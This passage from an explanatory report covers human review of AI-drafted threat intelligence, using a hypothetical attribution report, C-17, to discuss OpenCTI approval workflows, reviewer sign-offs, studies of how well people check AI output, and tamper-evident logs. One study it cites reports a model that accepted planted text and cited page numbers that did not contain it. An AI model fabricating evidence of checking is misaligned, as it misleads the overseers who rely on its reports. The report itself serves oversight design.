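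A wrote the new wording and then marked it reviewed, so nobody else compared "roughly even chance" with the evidence. The transition table would not allow this, but C-17's organisation makes an exception for changes that a reviewer makes during the review. The exception is reasonable for small corrections because a second review takes time. Another analyst should have checked version 2, however, because its judgement names an attacker to outsiders.

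The entries also show that no person opened P1 before the organisation relied on it. Software could block the move to "reviewed" until the reviewer had opened every cited passage. A would then have had to open P1, though not necessarily read it carefully.

### How OpenCTI handles drafts

OpenCTI is a platform in which organisations store and share threat intelligence. In 2026 its developer, Filigran, added a workflow that lets administrators define states and transitions much like those above.

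A draft in OpenCTI is a separate workspace where analysts can add, change or delete data without affecting the main knowledge base, so one draft can contain many judgements. When Filigran introduced these workspaces, a draft was normally either open or validated. According to Filigran's *Preview data ingestion with draft workspaces in OpenCTI 6.6*, validation merged a draft's contents into the main knowledge base and could not be undone, and anyone who could see a draft could validate it. If C-17's organisation had used that version, A could have added the attribution to the main knowledge base without B.

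Filigran tightened control over OpenCTI drafts in stages. OpenCTI's *Version 6.9.0* release notes announce lists of authorised members to protect drafts from unwanted changes or approval. Filigran's *OpenCTI v7* (2026), published in February, describes how users can be allowed to edit drafts but not validate them, and calls this a first step towards an approval process. A panel for comparing changes followed in late May, according to OpenCTI's release notes.

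The full workflow replaces the "open" and "validated" statuses with ones that administrators name. Filigran's *Intelligence Approval Workflows* presents it as a way to check analysts' notes, customers' reports and other manually submitted material.

#### Statuses, transitions and conditions

OpenCTI's *Draft workflow* describes how an administrator sets up the statuses a draft moves through. The feature is off by default. The administrator adds statuses, connects them with transitions and publishes the result, which OpenCTI calls a workflow definition. Each definition must have a single starting status, and every status must have a transition to or from it. A draft can't skip a status unless the administrator has added a transition that allows it.

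C-17's organisation might set up a workflow that runs from "New" through "In review" and "Reviewed" to "Approved", with a branch to "Rejected" and a transition from there back to "In review". It could restrict the transition to "Approved" to members of the managers' group, and other users would not see the option. Permission to edit a draft is separate from permission to move it forward, so B could approve a draft without being able to change it.

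Conditions can depend on the user, the user's group or organisation, or the draft's name. OpenCTI's examples do not include a condition that the approver did not write the draft, so an organisation may have to keep authors and approvers in different groups. Rules based on the draft's name are easy to avoid. For example, if a manager must approve drafts with "attribution" in the name, an analyst can call the draft "C-17 notes" instead.

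A single workflow applies to every draft on the platform, so an urgent list of malicious domains and an accusation against group G start on the same path unless the administrator adds branches for them. The paid Enterprise Edition can restrict who may move a draft between steps. The free Community Edition can enforce the order of the steps, but it can't reserve a step for managers in the same way.

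#### The step that admits the data

Draft data enters the main knowledge base through an action called "Validate Draft", which the administrator attaches to a transition between statuses. Every published workflow must include this action, but it need not be on the transition to "Approved". If the administrator attached it to the transition to "Reviewed", the data would enter the knowledge base before any manager had seen it, and a later move to "Approved" would only change the label. An auditor should therefore look for the validation event rather than rely on the status name.

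OpenCTI's *Workflows and assignation* describes an older "processing status" field that tracks the progress of objects such as reports. The field can help manage work, but an object marked "in progress" may already be in the main knowledge base and available to readers.

According to OpenCTI's *Draft workspaces*, the review tab shows the value in the main database beside the new value in the draft. For C-17, the agent wrote "likely" and A changed it to "roughly even chance" before the data reached the main database. The comparison would therefore probably show B a new attribution rated "roughly even chance", but not the agent's higher rating. B would need the judgement's own version history to see A's change.

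After validation the draft becomes read-only, and users can still see what it contained. However, that isn't always the same as what ends up in the knowledge base:

- A user can validate a draft while automatic processes are still working on it, and OpenCTI then discards their changes. If the check of the C-17 malware against VirusTotal was still running, its result would be lost.
- For an existing object, OpenCTI applies only the fields changed in the draft. If a colleague changed another field in the main knowledge base in the meantime, the result could be a combination that nobody reviewed.
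- Playbooks, which are automated sequences of actions, do not run inside drafts. Administrators can set them to run once a draft has completed approval.

Playbooks are the biggest concern for AI-written intelligence. In late May, OpenCTI's release notes listed a new playbook step in which an AI agent transforms a set of STIX objects. A model could therefore rewrite a judgement seconds after a person approved it. The audit log should record any such change as an edit, and the new version should return to "draft".

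#### Changed rules and old comments

When an administrator publishes a new workflow definition, it applies to existing drafts as well as new ones. Suppose an administrator had published a definition that let any analyst approve a draft on the evening of 7 September, between A's review and B's approval. B's entry would look the same under either set of rules. An investigator who opened the workflow in October would see only the current rules and could misjudge what "approved" required in September.

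OpenCTI doesn't allow users to publish a workflow definition that omits a status a draft is using. This prevents drafts from being left in a status that no longer exists, but a new definition can still change who may approve them. The log should therefore record the workflow version for each transition, and the organisation should keep a copy of every version. Shopify's Flow, a tool for automating online shops, similarly stores a history of edits to each workflow with the user's name and the time.

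Comments can mislead an investigator too. An administrator can configure OpenCTI to prompt for a comment when somebody rejects a draft, and the comment stays visible while the draft remains rejected. If the draft goes back for more work and somebody rejects it again without a new comment, the old comment reappears.

In a C-17 dispute, A might first reject the draft with the comment "no source for the domain registrations". The agent adds the source, and A rejects the new version because it ignores other groups that use the malware, but leaves the comment blank. A colleague would then see the earlier comment, about a problem the agent had already fixed. Making the comment mandatory would prevent this, and the audit log should store each comment with the rejection it explains, its author and the time.

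### Machine-created records and analyst queues

The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre uses Bayanat, a database for human rights documentation. Bayanat's *Workflow* lists eleven default statuses. A new record is either "Machine Created" or "Human Created". An administrator or moderator assigns it to an analyst, who processes it and marks it "Updated". Another analyst then compares every field with the source, and the record becomes "Peer Reviewed". If the reviewer finds problems, the original analyst corrects them and marks the record "Revisited".

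Reviewers leave comments but do not change the data, and the original analyst can't edit the record until the review is over. If C-17's organisation had worked this way, A would have written "other groups also use this malware; lower the likelihood" and somebody else would have made the change. The record would then have shown who proposed "roughly even chance" and who adopted it. The drawback is that every correction, however small, requires another handover.

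The "revisited" status is useful because it distinguishes corrected work from work that passed at the first attempt. It is easy to misread, though, because the reviewer checked the text before it was corrected, and Bayanat's described process does not require the same reviewer to check the corrections. For C-17, a revisited judgement should count as a draft until somebody has checked the changes.

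The "Machine Created" status records where an item came from, but it disappears as soon as somebody assigns the item. After review, a record created by a script can therefore have the same status as one created by a person. The C-17 record avoids this by keeping AI's part in a separate field. Bayanat also reserves "Machine Updated" for later automatic changes, which would at least alert people if a script altered a finalised record.

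Cisco researchers describe a different arrangement, a scored queue, for intelligence about attacks on language models. In the system presented by Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks*, software collects sources every night and gives each a priority:

$$P = \frac{T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E}{3}$$

*T* is the priority of the attack technique, *M* is the priority of the affected models, *S* is the credibility of the source and *E* is the ease of carrying out the attack. The resulting score lies between 0 and 5. Sources that score above a threshold go to human analysts, and the software archives the rest.

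Suppose a threat scores 4 for technique, 3 for models and 5 for ease. With a source credibility of 5, its priority is about 4.3, and with a credibility of 2, it is about 3.3. If the threshold were 4, an analyst would see the threat only when it came from the more credible source. No person considered the archived item, so its record should be marked "archived automatically" rather than "rejected" and should include the score and threshold.

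When an analyst picks an item from the queue, a language model drafts a report from the source text. Analysts check the draft against the source and compare it with earlier reports. Before they finish, the system publishes the draft to an internal knowledge base that engineers and product teams can search. Early access may help these teams prepare, but they could also rely on a mistake in the draft. The queue displays each item's triage status. Readers of the knowledge base would need to see that status too, but Swanda and colleagues do not say whether they can.

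### Hard cases

#### An edit after approval

B approved version 2 of C-17. If an analyst changes "roughly even chance" back to "likely" before release, the new text is version 3, which nobody has approved. The release software can detect this by comparing the hash of the outgoing text with the hash in B's approval. Version 2 remains approved, so the organisation can still release it.

A small edit can change a report's meaning, so it is safer to treat every edit as a new version than to exempt small corrections. Changing "C-17" to "C-71", for example, would attribute a different set of break-ins to G. When little has changed, showing B only the difference makes approval quick. Formatting that the software adds automatically, such as a page number, can stay outside the hashed text.

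#### A report with one unreviewed paragraph

A report should take the state of its least advanced judgement, so a report with thirty judgements is still a draft if analysts have reviewed only twenty-nine. GCVE's "partial" review label would be accurate for this report, but readers would not know which judgement was unreviewed, and it could be the attribution.

When a paragraph contains an unfinished judgement, the organisation can wait, remove the paragraph or release it with a clear label. Removing it is safe only if no other judgement depends on it, and its record should list any that do. OpenCTI's workflow moves the whole draft between states, so analysts would have to put the unfinished judgement in a separate draft.

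#### An urgent release before review

During an attack, a report may have to be published before a reviewer is available. Whitehall Publisher has a "force publish" option for such cases. The user must give a reason, and the system marks the document "not reviewed" until an editor has checked and approved it. When the government added the reason prompt, it expected this to help editors keep track of work that no second person had checked (*Force publish and compare versions*, 2013).

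Once the editor approves the document, the "not reviewed" flag disappears. The audit log should still record the release without review, because partners may have acted on the document before it was reviewed. If the duty manager had released C-17 at 10:00 on 7 September and A had reviewed it at 14:10, an investigator would need to know that the partners had the agent's unchecked "likely" for more than four hours. A should review the released text, even if somebody has since improved it, and the partners should receive the result of the review.

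Urgent release can become a habit, and a count of the log entries would show whether it has. A team that uses it for two reports a year probably has sound reasons, but one that uses it for half its reports either has too few reviewers or no longer takes review seriously.

#### A reviewer who disagrees

A reviewer can check a judgement thoroughly and still think it is wrong. Suppose the agent rates G's involvement as "likely", and A thinks it should be "unlikely" while another analyst agrees with the agent. If they settled on "roughly even chance", the report would express a view that neither analyst holds, and readers would not learn that they disagreed.

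"Reviewed" should mean that somebody checked the judgement and recorded any objection next to it. B can decide whether to release the judgement, and should say why if the objection stands. The partners may benefit from a sentence saying that analysts disagreed about whether the malware is distinctive.

Using an agent to redraft adds another risk, because a reviewer can easily return the draft ten times until it contains the conclusion they wanted. A human author would probably object by the third time. Keeping each returned version, with the reason it was returned, makes this visible.

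#### Automated feeds that skip the draft stage

Organisations often load indicators straight from commercial or government feeds. Filigran argues that manual submissions need a review step that automated sources "have often already earned". Trusting a feed with a good record is sensible, since nobody could read every entry in a list of thousands of domains, but it means that nobody in the organisation has reviewed the individual item. The item's log entry should therefore read "admitted under feed rule", with the name of the person who approved the rule and the date.

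Such trust should also be limited to the kind of content for which the supplier earned it. A supplier that has provided accurate file hashes for years may begin to add attributions written by a model. Help Net Security's *Filigran launches XTM One to automate CTEM with AI agents* reports that Filigran's products now include agents that take in and enrich intelligence and write reports. If the C-17 agent could submit its output as a trusted feed, its "likely" would reach the knowledge base without A or B.

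Checking a random sample is a practical compromise, although small samples offer little reassurance. If an analyst checks 20 items and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. With 300 items and no errors, the upper limit falls to about 1 per cent.

### The cost of waiting

The agent drafted C-17, and A reviewed it four and a half hours later. B approved it about twenty hours after that. A warning held for A's review would have come too late for the ARTEX victims whose attackers gained privileged access in under three hours.

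The choice can be put as a rough comparison. Holding a judgement for review is worthwhile if

$$p \times L > c \times t$$

where *p* is the chance that review would prevent a serious error, *L* the loss from releasing that error, *c* the cost of each hour's delay and *t* the number of hours.

The following figures for two parts of the C-17 report are invented. For a malicious domain, if *p* is 0.2 and blocking a harmless site costs £1,000, review saves £200 on average. If every hour without the block costs £500, waiting four and a half hours costs £2,250, so it is better to release the domain at once. For the attribution, if *p* is again 0.2 but a false accusation costs £100,000, review saves £20,000 on average. A day's delay at £100 an hour costs only £2,400, so it is better to review the attribution before releasing it.

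The hardest number to estimate is *p*, because an organisation can count only the serious errors its reviewers noticed and corrected. The loss is easier to reduce. A partner can unblock a domain within minutes of a correction, but a public accusation against a group, or the government behind it, is very hard to retract.

Swanda and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the tools that block attacks. They test new detection rules on stored data and in a trial environment, release them gradually to customers, and keep earlier versions ready in case something goes wrong. Changes to their machine-learning models take days to weeks because the effects are harder to predict. They also point to security companies whose faulty updates broke customers' systems, so fast release can also do harm. Their paper gives no figures for errors caught or hours saved, so it supports the design only as a description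 of working practice.

For C-17, the organisation could have sent the domains and the malware hash on the morning of 7 September, marked "not reviewed", with instructions for removing them. Partners can block a domain without knowing who registered it, so the attribution could have waited for A and B, and for somebody to open P1.

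## Reviewer identity and what a sign-off shows

The C-17 log names A as the reviewer and B as the approver, but those entries alone don't show that either person is answerable for the judgement or checked it. The organisation's rules determine who is answerable. If they make the approver answerable for a release, B is answerable for C-17 however long B spent on it. Whether anyone checked the judgement depends on what A and B did, and neither of them opened P1.

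### What identifies a reviewer

If "reviewed by A" is only text in a field, anyone with editing rights could have typed it. The entry is much stronger evidence if it includes an authenticated account, the role A held at the time, a digital signature over the exact version A saw, and a statement of what the sign-off means.

People can use an authenticated account only after proving who they are, for example with a password and a code from a phone. The software should take the reviewer's name from the login and store the role they hold when they sign off. Otherwise, if B moves to another department in October, an investigator who looks up B's current job might wrongly conclude that B had no authority to approve C-17.

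A digital signature links a person to a text. The software computes the hash of version 2 and signs it with A's private key, a secret number that only A should hold. Anyone with A's public key can then confirm that A's private key signed that exact text, because the signature would not match an edited version.

The signature can't show that A was at the keyboard, because a thief who copied the key could produce the same signature. It also can't show what was on the screen. If the approval page leaves out the alternatives considered, B could sign a record that contains them without seeing them. For high-stakes judgements, the organisation should therefore keep a copy of the approval page as the software displayed it.

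The stated meaning of a sign-off is whether the person signed as author, checker or approver. Reviewer A needs two entries for C-17, one as author of "roughly even chance" and one as checker of the rest. With only a single "signed by A", an investigator could miss that nobody else checked the new phrase.

### The precedent in 21 CFR Part 11

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule 21 CFR Part 11 covers electronic signatures on records that FDA regulations require. It sets the conditions under which the FDA treats these signatures as equivalent to handwritten ones. The rule does not cover threat intelligence, but most of its requirements, set out in eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), transfer easily to C-17.

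| Provision | Requirement | Effect in the C-17 case |
|---|---|---|
| 11.50 | Show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature | "A, 7 September, 14:10, review" appears on every readable copy |
| 11.70 | Link the signature to its record so that nobody can transfer it by ordinary means | Nobody can move B's approval from version 2 to version 3 |
| 11.100 | Verify each signer's identity, and never reuse or reassign a signature | A's successor gets a new signature |
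| 11.200 | Use at least two components, such as an identification code and a password, unless the signature is biometric | A colleague at A's unlocked laptop still can't sign as A |
| 11.10(e) | Keep a time-stamped audit trail in which changes do not obscure earlier entries | The agent's "likely" stays visible |
| 11.10(g) | Let only authorised people sign | A can't sign as approver |
| 11.10(j) | Hold people accountable, in written policies, for actions under their signatures | B can't disown the approval |

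Under 11.200, an organisation must also set up its signatures so that using someone else's takes at least two people working together. A system that let an administrator reset A's password and then sign as A, alone, would break this rule.

Part 11 does not always require a digital signature. Within a closed system, where the people responsible for the records control access, a click confirmed with a code and password can be enough. For open systems, the rule adds measures such as encryption and digital signatures where necessary. C-17's organisation could likewise use a password for B's approval and a digital signature on the copy for the six partners.

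The rule requires signers to have suitable training and experience, but not to have read what they sign. "Review" is only one of the meanings they can attach to a signature. C-17 could satisfy every row of the table even if nobody had opened P1. Narrower meanings would help. A could truthfully have signed "checked against the incident file only", and B would then have known that the public reports were still unchecked.

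### Separation of duties and shared accounts

Separation of duties means that no one can complete a risky process alone. The transition table applies this principle by barring authors from reviewing their own drafts, though C-17's organisation made an exception for A's edit. Part 11 requires checks on authority and, where appropriate, on the order of steps, but it has no general rule that the author and reviewer must differ. An organisation has to add that rule itself, and its software should compare people instead of accounts. Otherwise, an analyst who also has an administrator account could write a draft with one account and approve it with the other.

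Two signatures can also rest on a single check. The second reviewer may have skipped the sources because the first had reviewed them, while the first may have been less careful because the second still had to approve the result. If each reviewer records what they opened when they sign, readers can easily see when only one of them opened the sources.

A sign-off from a shared account doesn't identify the reviewer. Suppose five managers use one "duty-manager" login at night, and the log shows an urgent release at 02:00. The rota might suggest who did it, but any of the five could deny it. It is better to give each manager a personal account that holds the duty role only during their shift.

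The same problem arises when an agent uses a person's account. If the C-17 agent had fetched P1 under A's login, the log would show that A opened P1, and an investigator would wrongly conclude that A had checked it. Agents therefore need their own accounts.

### A second AI as the reviewer

An organisation with too few reviewers may ask another model to check its drafts. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, so a different model may find errors that the first one misses. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. The study did not measure false alarms, which would also add up when an organisation pools several reviewers.

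The number of errors an AI reviewer catches depends heavily on how much source material it can look up. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a model checked AI-written briefs against company statements but could open only a limited number of lines from those statements. On 25 defective drafts at each limit, it caught none of the errors with no lines, 32 per cent with one, 48 per cent with three and all of them with nine. If an AI reviewer of C-17 received only the draft, it could check the wording and logic, but not whether P1 supported the attribution.

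An AI reviewer can also produce false evidence of checking. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025) describes a test in which researchers inserted four random pieces of text into a table of facts drawn from published sources. The model accepted three of them as correct and, for two, cited page numbers supposedly containing the text. Software should check such citations against the stored copy before anyone relies on them.

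AI review may be poorly suited to attribution. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports on agents that reviewed 72 student research projects. They reliably caught problems with code and data but missed problems of interpretation and context, and whether somebody copied G's tools is mostly a question of interpretation.

When an AI model does the checking, the record should label the work "AI-checked" and include the model snapshot, the prompt, the sources the model opened and what it found. An AI check alone does not make a judgement "reviewed". If a human reviewer only reads the AI's findings and clicks "accept", the entry should record that, because they have reviewed the findings but not the sources.

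### Approving a tool is not approving a conclusion

Some agents ask for permission before they use a tool. OpenCTI's *Interactions using AI (chatbot)* describes how its assistant stops at a restricted tool, displays the tool's name and the request details, and offers three answers. "Approve" allows the action once. "Decline" blocks it, and the user can add a reason. "Yes, always" allows it and saves the permission, which also applies to other conversations and to scheduled runs with nobody present, until the user revokes it.

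Suppose the C-17 agent worked this way. On 20 August, A chooses "Yes, always" for a tool that downloads web pages. On 7 September, a scheduled run uses the tool to fetch P1 while A is in a meeting. If the log entry reads "approved by A", a reader could easily think that A had looked at P1, or even endorsed how the agent used it. An accurate entry would be "Allowed under A's standing permission of 20 August".

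Even a one-time approval is about whether an action is safe or appropriate. A might let the agent download P1 because the address is harmless, before anyone knows what the report contains. The log should therefore record permission to act and approval of a judgement as different event types.

Missing approvals are also easy to misread. Administrators choose which tools are restricted in XTM One, Filigran's agent product, and if they restrict none, the approval prompt never appears. Features that run unattended, such as an AI agent in a playbook, can't display the prompt, so they stop and report that they needed approval. OpenCTI's documentation of this behavior is marked as under construction, so the details may change.

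Supervising an agent can still reveal things that the final draft can't. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its outputs alone and need to supervise it while it works. If A had seen each search, A might have noticed that the agent was looking only for evidence about group G. However, in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), regular AI users said they sometimes approved commands without examining them.

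### How well people check AI output

There seems to be no published controlled study of people reviewing AI-drafted threat intelligence. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of 74 studies, lists unvalidated oversight among the weaknesses of agent-based systems. *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, by Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, reports an experiment with 30 participants, but it concerned the value AI adds to analysis. The best available evidence on security analysts comes from research on suspicious emails.

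#### Security analysts

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, randomly divided 167 professional security analysts into three groups. Each analyst classified 25 emails as malicious or not. One group of 56 saw the verdicts and explanations of Microsoft's agent, a control group of 52 worked without it, and the third group received the emails in the agent's order but did not see its verdicts. The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono introduced errors by reversing verdicts and supplying plausible explanations. Each queue contained one wrong "malicious" verdict and one wrong "not malicious" verdict.

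| Agent's verdict | What the figures measure | Saw the verdict | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct "malicious" | Analysts who classified the email correctly | 88% | 82% |
| Correct "not malicious" | Analysts who classified the email correctly | 86% | 65% |
| Wrong "malicious" | Analysts who classified the email wrongly | 54% | 48% |
| Wrong "not malicious" | Analysts who classified the email wrongly | 46% | 17% |

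The agent helped analysts when it correctly identified harmless emails, but when it wrongly cleared a malicious email, they missed the threat far more often than the control group did (p = 0.001).

Bono concludes that analysts were not rubber-stamping the agent's "malicious" verdicts, because the 6-percentage-point difference was not statistically significant. That conclusion is too strong for the data. With one such error per analyst, a rough 95 per cent interval runs from 13 points fewer mistakes to 25 points more. The study also comes from Microsoft, which sells the agent.

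Classifying an email is easier than attributing an intrusion, so the percentages don't carry over to C-17, but the pattern might. If the agent wrote that it had found no sign of another group copying G's tools, A could be less inclined to look for one.

The way an agent explains its recommendations also affects how well people review them. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, tested four kinds of explanation on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students, who each classified 16 security alerts. Their accuracy was 65 per cent with confidence displays, 71 per cent with short written reasons, 78 per cent when the software explained what would have changed its recommendation, and 82 per cent with a combination of styles. Written reasons were the quickest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. The sample was small, and Rajhans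 works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks. No participants worked without AI, so the study can't show whether the AI helped overall.

#### Other reviewers

Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 79 per cent of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that a judgement is sound.

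In that study, advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17 per cent, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Training in AI may not be enough either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course. Those who could consult deliberately flawed ChatGPT advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those offered sound advice.

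*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public on an imaginary targeting task. The cadets were less prone to over-rely on the AI's advice. The researchers think military training may explain this but say they can't prove it.

*For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 per cent to 7.8 per cent. Doctors can often check such notes against their own memory of the appointment, but A has no such memory of the C-17 break-ins and has to rely on the documents.

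One remedy is to ask reviewers for their own answer before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. A would read the incident file and public reports, write down a likelihood, and only then see the agent's "likely". This uses up much of the time the agent was supposed to save, so it is best kept for high-stakes judgements.

A better display does not guarantee better review. In one of three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface made people more confident and helped them find an agent's errors faster, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

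### Measuring review

Workload is the easiest thing to measure. An analyst who reviews 200 items in an eight-hour day has an average of 2.4 minutes for each. That is enough time to review a duplicate domain, but too little to check an attribution against a forty-page report. In the simulations in *For the record*, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit one AI-drafted note.

Spending too little time on a review is good evidence that nobody checked properly, but a longer review may also have been careless. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. They may have spent some of the extra time repairing the defect. Participants who caught it also spent a larger share of their time not typing, so an organisation that counts keystrokes or clicks could mistake careful reading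 for idleness.

The share of cited sources that a reviewer opened is more informative. For C-17, A opened one of three. Rajhans similarly recommends logging which explanations an analyst viewed before approving an action. But people can open a document without reading it, especially if they know that the software counts how many they open.

An organisation can test whether reviewers find mistakes by planting known errors in drafts. If its reviewers catch 35 of 50, the catch rate is 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 56 to 81 per cent (by the Wilson method, which suits small samples). If another team caught 40 of 50, its interval would be about 67 to 89 per cent, so this test alone would not be enough to show which team was better. Estimating the rate to within 5 percentage points would take more than 300 planted errors.

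The organisation also needs to count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked AI assessments of teaching videos caught 44 per cent of planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of correct outputs. Suppose 10 of the day's 200 items are wrong, and a reviewer catches 70 per cent of errors and wrongly flags 10 per cent of correct items. The reviewer will catch 7 errors, miss 3 and wrongly flag 19 correct items, so most of the flags will be mistaken.

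The planted errors should resemble the mistakes that agents make, such as the mislabelled commit identifier and attack technique that Chen and colleagues describe. They also found that AI drafts often gave too little detail about attackers, so some tests should remove something important, such as the sentence in P1 that says other groups use the same malware. *EduPanel* found that experts caught 55 per cent of the largest planted errors but only 29 per cent of the smallest, so a test made up of obvious mistakes would overstate how well reviewers catch errors.

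A planted error must not reach a partner, so the software should block the release of any draft that contains one. Once the test is over, the log should show that the error was part of a test, so that a later investigator does not mistake it for a real one.

### Whether to name reviewers

A name lets an investigator ask A why the likelihood changed, and lets a manager notice that one reviewer keeps missing the same kind of error. Naming reviewers may also make them more careful. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), how much people over-rely on automated output seems to vary with accountability, among other things.

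Names also make it easy to blame the wrong person. SecureWorld's *Why AI Is Actually Increasing the Cognitive Load on Cyber Teams* describes a survey in which half of organisations held the human decision-maker accountable when an AI mistake caused a security failure, and nearly 18 per cent had no clear owner. SecureWorld argues that analysts who carry this risk need the authority, training and time to overrule the AI. ICD 505 similarly makes staff accountable for analysis derived from AI. If a manager had assigned 200 items to A that day, the record should show it, because the manager would share responsibility for a hurried review.

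Retaliation is a more serious risk. C-17 names a group that may have a government behind it, and anyone identified as the reviewer could face harassment, hacking or legal trouble abroad. A leaked list of reviewers and their cases would also help attackers choose whom to impersonate or recruit.

Role-based pseudonyms reduce these risks. The partners would see "Reviewer 14, malware analyst", while the organisation keeps a separate register that links the number to the reviewer's name. Opening the register should require two people and leave a log entry. Partners could still see that the reviewer and approver were different people and recognise Reviewer 14 in other reports.

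Each pseudonym must belong permanently to one person. If successive managers all signed as "duty manager", the organisation would recreate the shared account. Pseudonyms would not satisfy Part 11, which requires the signer's printed name on every readable copy. They also give little protection in a small team, where a reviewer's specialism and a few time stamps may be enough to identify them.

A digital signature with a certificate in A's name would also reveal who Reviewer 14 is, so the organisation can check A's signature internally and sign the partners' copy with its own key. It can also tell the partners that Reviewer 14 opened the incident file but neither public report, which is more useful to them than A's name.

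## Append-only records and how tampering is detected

The partners can rely on the statement that Reviewer 14 never opened P1 only if nobody has changed the log since September. Suppose P1's publisher withdraws it in October, and an embarrassed manager then adds an entry showing that A opened P1 on the afternoon of 7 September. Append-only storage should prevent this, because it accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Corrections are also added as new entries.

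Somebody can alter almost any log, including one designed to be append-only. The best designs only ensure that a person who kept an earlier hash can detect the change. Even an unaltered log may be unreliable, because its entries may have been wrong or incomplete from the start.

### Access rules, write-once storage and tamper-evident logs

The simplest protection is an access rule that lets the agent's software, A and B add entries to the database but not change or delete them. This prevents accidents and most casual misuse. However, an administrator can usually turn off the rule, edit an entry and turn it back on, and the database may then look as if the edited text had always been there.

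Write-once storage prevents data from being overwritten or deleted before a set date. Many products enforce this in software and store the data on ordinary disks, so an insider with full control of the system, or with physical access to the disks, may still get around it. The organisation that owns the log could also copy it to a new device and leave out an awkward entry. Partners can't inspect the device, so they have to trust the organisation that the log hasn't been altered.

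A tamper-evident log lets anyone who kept an earlier hash detect a changed entry, but it doesn't prevent the change. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) presents a design for one. In their slides, Crosby and Wallach object that the security of write-only devices depends on the devices working correctly, and propose that whoever runs the log should have to prove that it is working correctly.

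An organisation can use all three. Access rules prevent most tampering, hashes can reveal the rest, and a write-once copy preserves the original wording.

### Hash chains

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns any text into 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts that give the same result. But anyone who can edit an entry can also replace its hash if the hash is stored beside it.

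A hash chain links the entries by including the previous hash in each new one:

$$h_i = \text{SHA-256}(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is entry *i*, and $\|$ means joining the two pieces of data. Changing one entry changes its hash and every hash after it.

Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to time-stamp a digital document*, proposed dating documents with linked hashes. A time-stamping service links each customer's hash to the ones before it, so it can't quietly insert a back-dated document into a series that other customers already rely on. Haber and Stornetta say their methods make back-dating infeasible even if the service colludes with the customer, and keep the documents completely private. In *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, they add that the security also depends on certain hash values remaining reliably available.

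C-17's organisation would fail that condition if it kept every copy of the chain on its own server. The manager could insert the false entry and recompute all the later hashes in under a second, and the new chain would be as consistent as the old one.

In the late 1990s, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey developed a way to protect the log on a computer that an attacker may later take over. The computer authenticates each entry with a secret key, then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old key. An attacker who breaks in on Friday gets the current key but can't compute Thursday's keys from it, so can't forge Thursday's entries. A trusted machine elsewhere keeps the original key and uses it to check the log.

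This would protect the C-17 log from an outside attacker, but not from the organisation itself, which controls the computer from the first entry and could keep the old keys. Crosby and Wallach therefore treat the log's operator as untrusted from the beginning.

Hash chains are also slow to check. To show that the entry containing the agent's "likely" belongs to a chain, the organisation has to supply a hash or entry for every later link. Crosby and Wallach estimate that this could take 800 megabytes for a log with 80 million events. Their prototype needed 3 kilobytes because it arranged the hashes in a tree.

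### Merkle trees

In a Merkle tree, software hashes each entry, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, remains. Like the last hash of a chain, the root depends on every entry, but the path from any entry to the root is much shorter.

Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, also known as RFC 6962, give exact formulas. They designed their logs for the certificates that let a browser check it has reached the real website, so that a site's owner can notice a certificate they never asked for. The tree is essentially the one that Crosby and Wallach proposed, and it works for any kind of entry:

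$$\text{leaf} = \text{SHA-256}(\mathtt{0x00} \,\|\, \text{entry})$$

$$\text{node} = \text{SHA-256}(\mathtt{0x01} \,\|\, \text{left hash} \,\|\, \text{right hash})$$

The extra byte at the front distinguishes entries from nodes. Without it, somebody could present two joined hashes as an entry, and its hash would match a node in the tree. The number of entries does not have to be a power of two. In a tree with *n* entries, the left branch contains the first *k*, where *k* is the largest power of two smaller than *n*.

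The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards, has since replaced RFC 6962 with RFC 9162, but the formulas are still in use. Sigsum, a project that develops transparency logs, uses the same two prefixes in its code and notes that consistency proofs work the same way under both documents.

#### The C-17 tree

The table shows a shortened log for C-17 with eight entries. A full log would also contain the model's thirty responses.

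| Entry | Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 September, 09:12 | Agent fetches P1 |
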